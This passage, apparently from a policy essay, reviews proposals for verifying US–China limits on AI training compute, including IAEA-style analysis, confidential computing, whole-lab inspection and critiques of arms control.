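Scher and colleagues would instead start with an executive council of the United States and China, and support each country's own efforts to check the other. This arrangement reflects the power the two countries hold. But if a finding required both countries' votes, the accused country could block it, and each would be left with its own conclusion.

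Whoever decides whether the limit has been broken can look at a country's entire program as well as at single sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA does this for nuclear programs. Roughly once a year, its analysts compare a state's reports with inspectors' findings and other sources, such as trade data, scientific papers and news reports. A database collects public material twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. She considers mandatory hardware inventories much less feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

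A review of all the sites in a country can reveal a pattern that inspecting a single site would miss. Suppose a country has 20 sites with 10,000 H100s each, and inspectors can account for 98% of the computing at every site. An inspector might reasonably attribute each 2% gap to measurement error. But the 20 gaps add up to 4,000 H100s, which could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If the gaps were random errors, some sites would probably appear to have done less computing than they declared, and the chance of all 20 erring in the suspicious direction would be about one in a million. But a fault shared by the meters could skew every reading in the same direction, so the analysts should recalibrate them before accusing anyone.

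### Daley's loop

Investigations can also reveal secrets unrelated to compliance. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that this can set off a loop. A government that fears for its secrets restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite this doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid for its secrets. AI speeds up the loop by extracting more secrets from the same data.

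The argument depends on the idea that no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a nuclear test ban emphasized how well a cavity might muffle an explosion, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to build one and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides had real technical arguments. Daley expects a similar dispute over compute limits, in which some objections will expose genuine defects and others will be attempts to defeat the agreement.

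Methods that protect confidentiality weaken the loop more at some points than at others, and they are most convincing against theft. A trusted computer that reports only "yes" or "no" once a day releases 365 bits of information a year. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so nobody could steal the model that way. But if each daily answer indicates whether a site was training, a rival could work out when a laboratory started and finished each model. Monthly answers would reveal less but also give later warning.

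The technology for such narrow answers is imperfect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that recent chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on private data and learn only the result. The board doubts that this protection would withstand every state. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. The board also suggests neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together, which would reduce the need to trust either side's hardware.

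The loop is hardest to avoid after an alarm. Routine checks can produce a single yes or no, but investigators need details, and in the procedure above they may end up reading a foreign company's code. The inspected country therefore loses some secrecy with every false alarm. A government that wanted its rival's secrets might even welcome false alarms at the rival's sites and push for a more sensitive test.

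Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But the American inspectors could do much of their work at the gate, because missiles had to leave the factory. Inspectors of AI training would need to know more about what happens inside the data center, since a training run never has to leave it.

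Daley wants technical bodies to measure what each monitoring method reveals beyond compliance, including what a rival could learn by combining many answers. He cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, and acknowledges that this is far from protecting a whole system against a hostile state. He also proposes that experts from both countries test methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which he considers far too long for AI.

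### Could verification start now?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes the most confident claim that verification is ready. It proposes whole-lab inspection, which would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. The companies already collect most of these records. To find projects outside the known laboratories, the inspectors would compare chip makers' sales with declared computing power, and use satellite images and electricity data as a backup.

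The proposal avoids Daley's loop by accepting that inspections will leak some information. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal much of what inspectors would see, so the extra loss would be small. This may be true of research ideas that employees carry from one company to another, but it is less convincing for clusters that also do military or intelligence work.

Whole-lab inspection would make it very hard for a company to conduct a large forbidden run in an inspected laboratory. It would do much less against a government that put a separate team and undeclared chips somewhere else, because detection would then depend entirely on the chip count. Nobody has tested the proposal between rival states. AI Frontiers says it needs no new technology and could support many years of delay while engineers develop better tools, but gives no estimate of how long it would take to set up.

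Scher and colleagues also think governments could start with human inspectors. Their draft agreement gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, and would rely more on controls built into the chips once those exist. In November 2025, they judged the agreement technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but said the political will was missing. They also warned that waiting could make verification harder, as chips spread and the supply chain becomes less concentrated.

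Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they also think a state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They do not say how long that would take.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about the prospects for verification hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic thought it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. The optimistic estimate seems to leave out the cost of replacing chips already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so devices that engineers can add to existing chips look far more practical for an early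 agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the main obstacle is China's government. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, but they expect Beijing to sign and then cheat. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing its rival down. They also call meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary, in a section they disclose in a footnote was largely written by the AI model Claude. One reason they give is that the same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without any visible change. That is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a training limit doesn't restrict use. They also say that computing time is not amenable to inspection, which goes too far, since inspectors can count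 the chips at a known site and calculate the most it could have computed.

Their distrust of Beijing does not by itself rule out verification, because a verifier should assume that the other side may cheat. It is a stronger objection to enforcement, because no treaty body could force China or the United States to shut down a data center. The other country could impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or resume its own training, and the threat of these might deter a violation. But if the evidence arrived only after the model was finished, the violator could keep the model and dispute the evidence.
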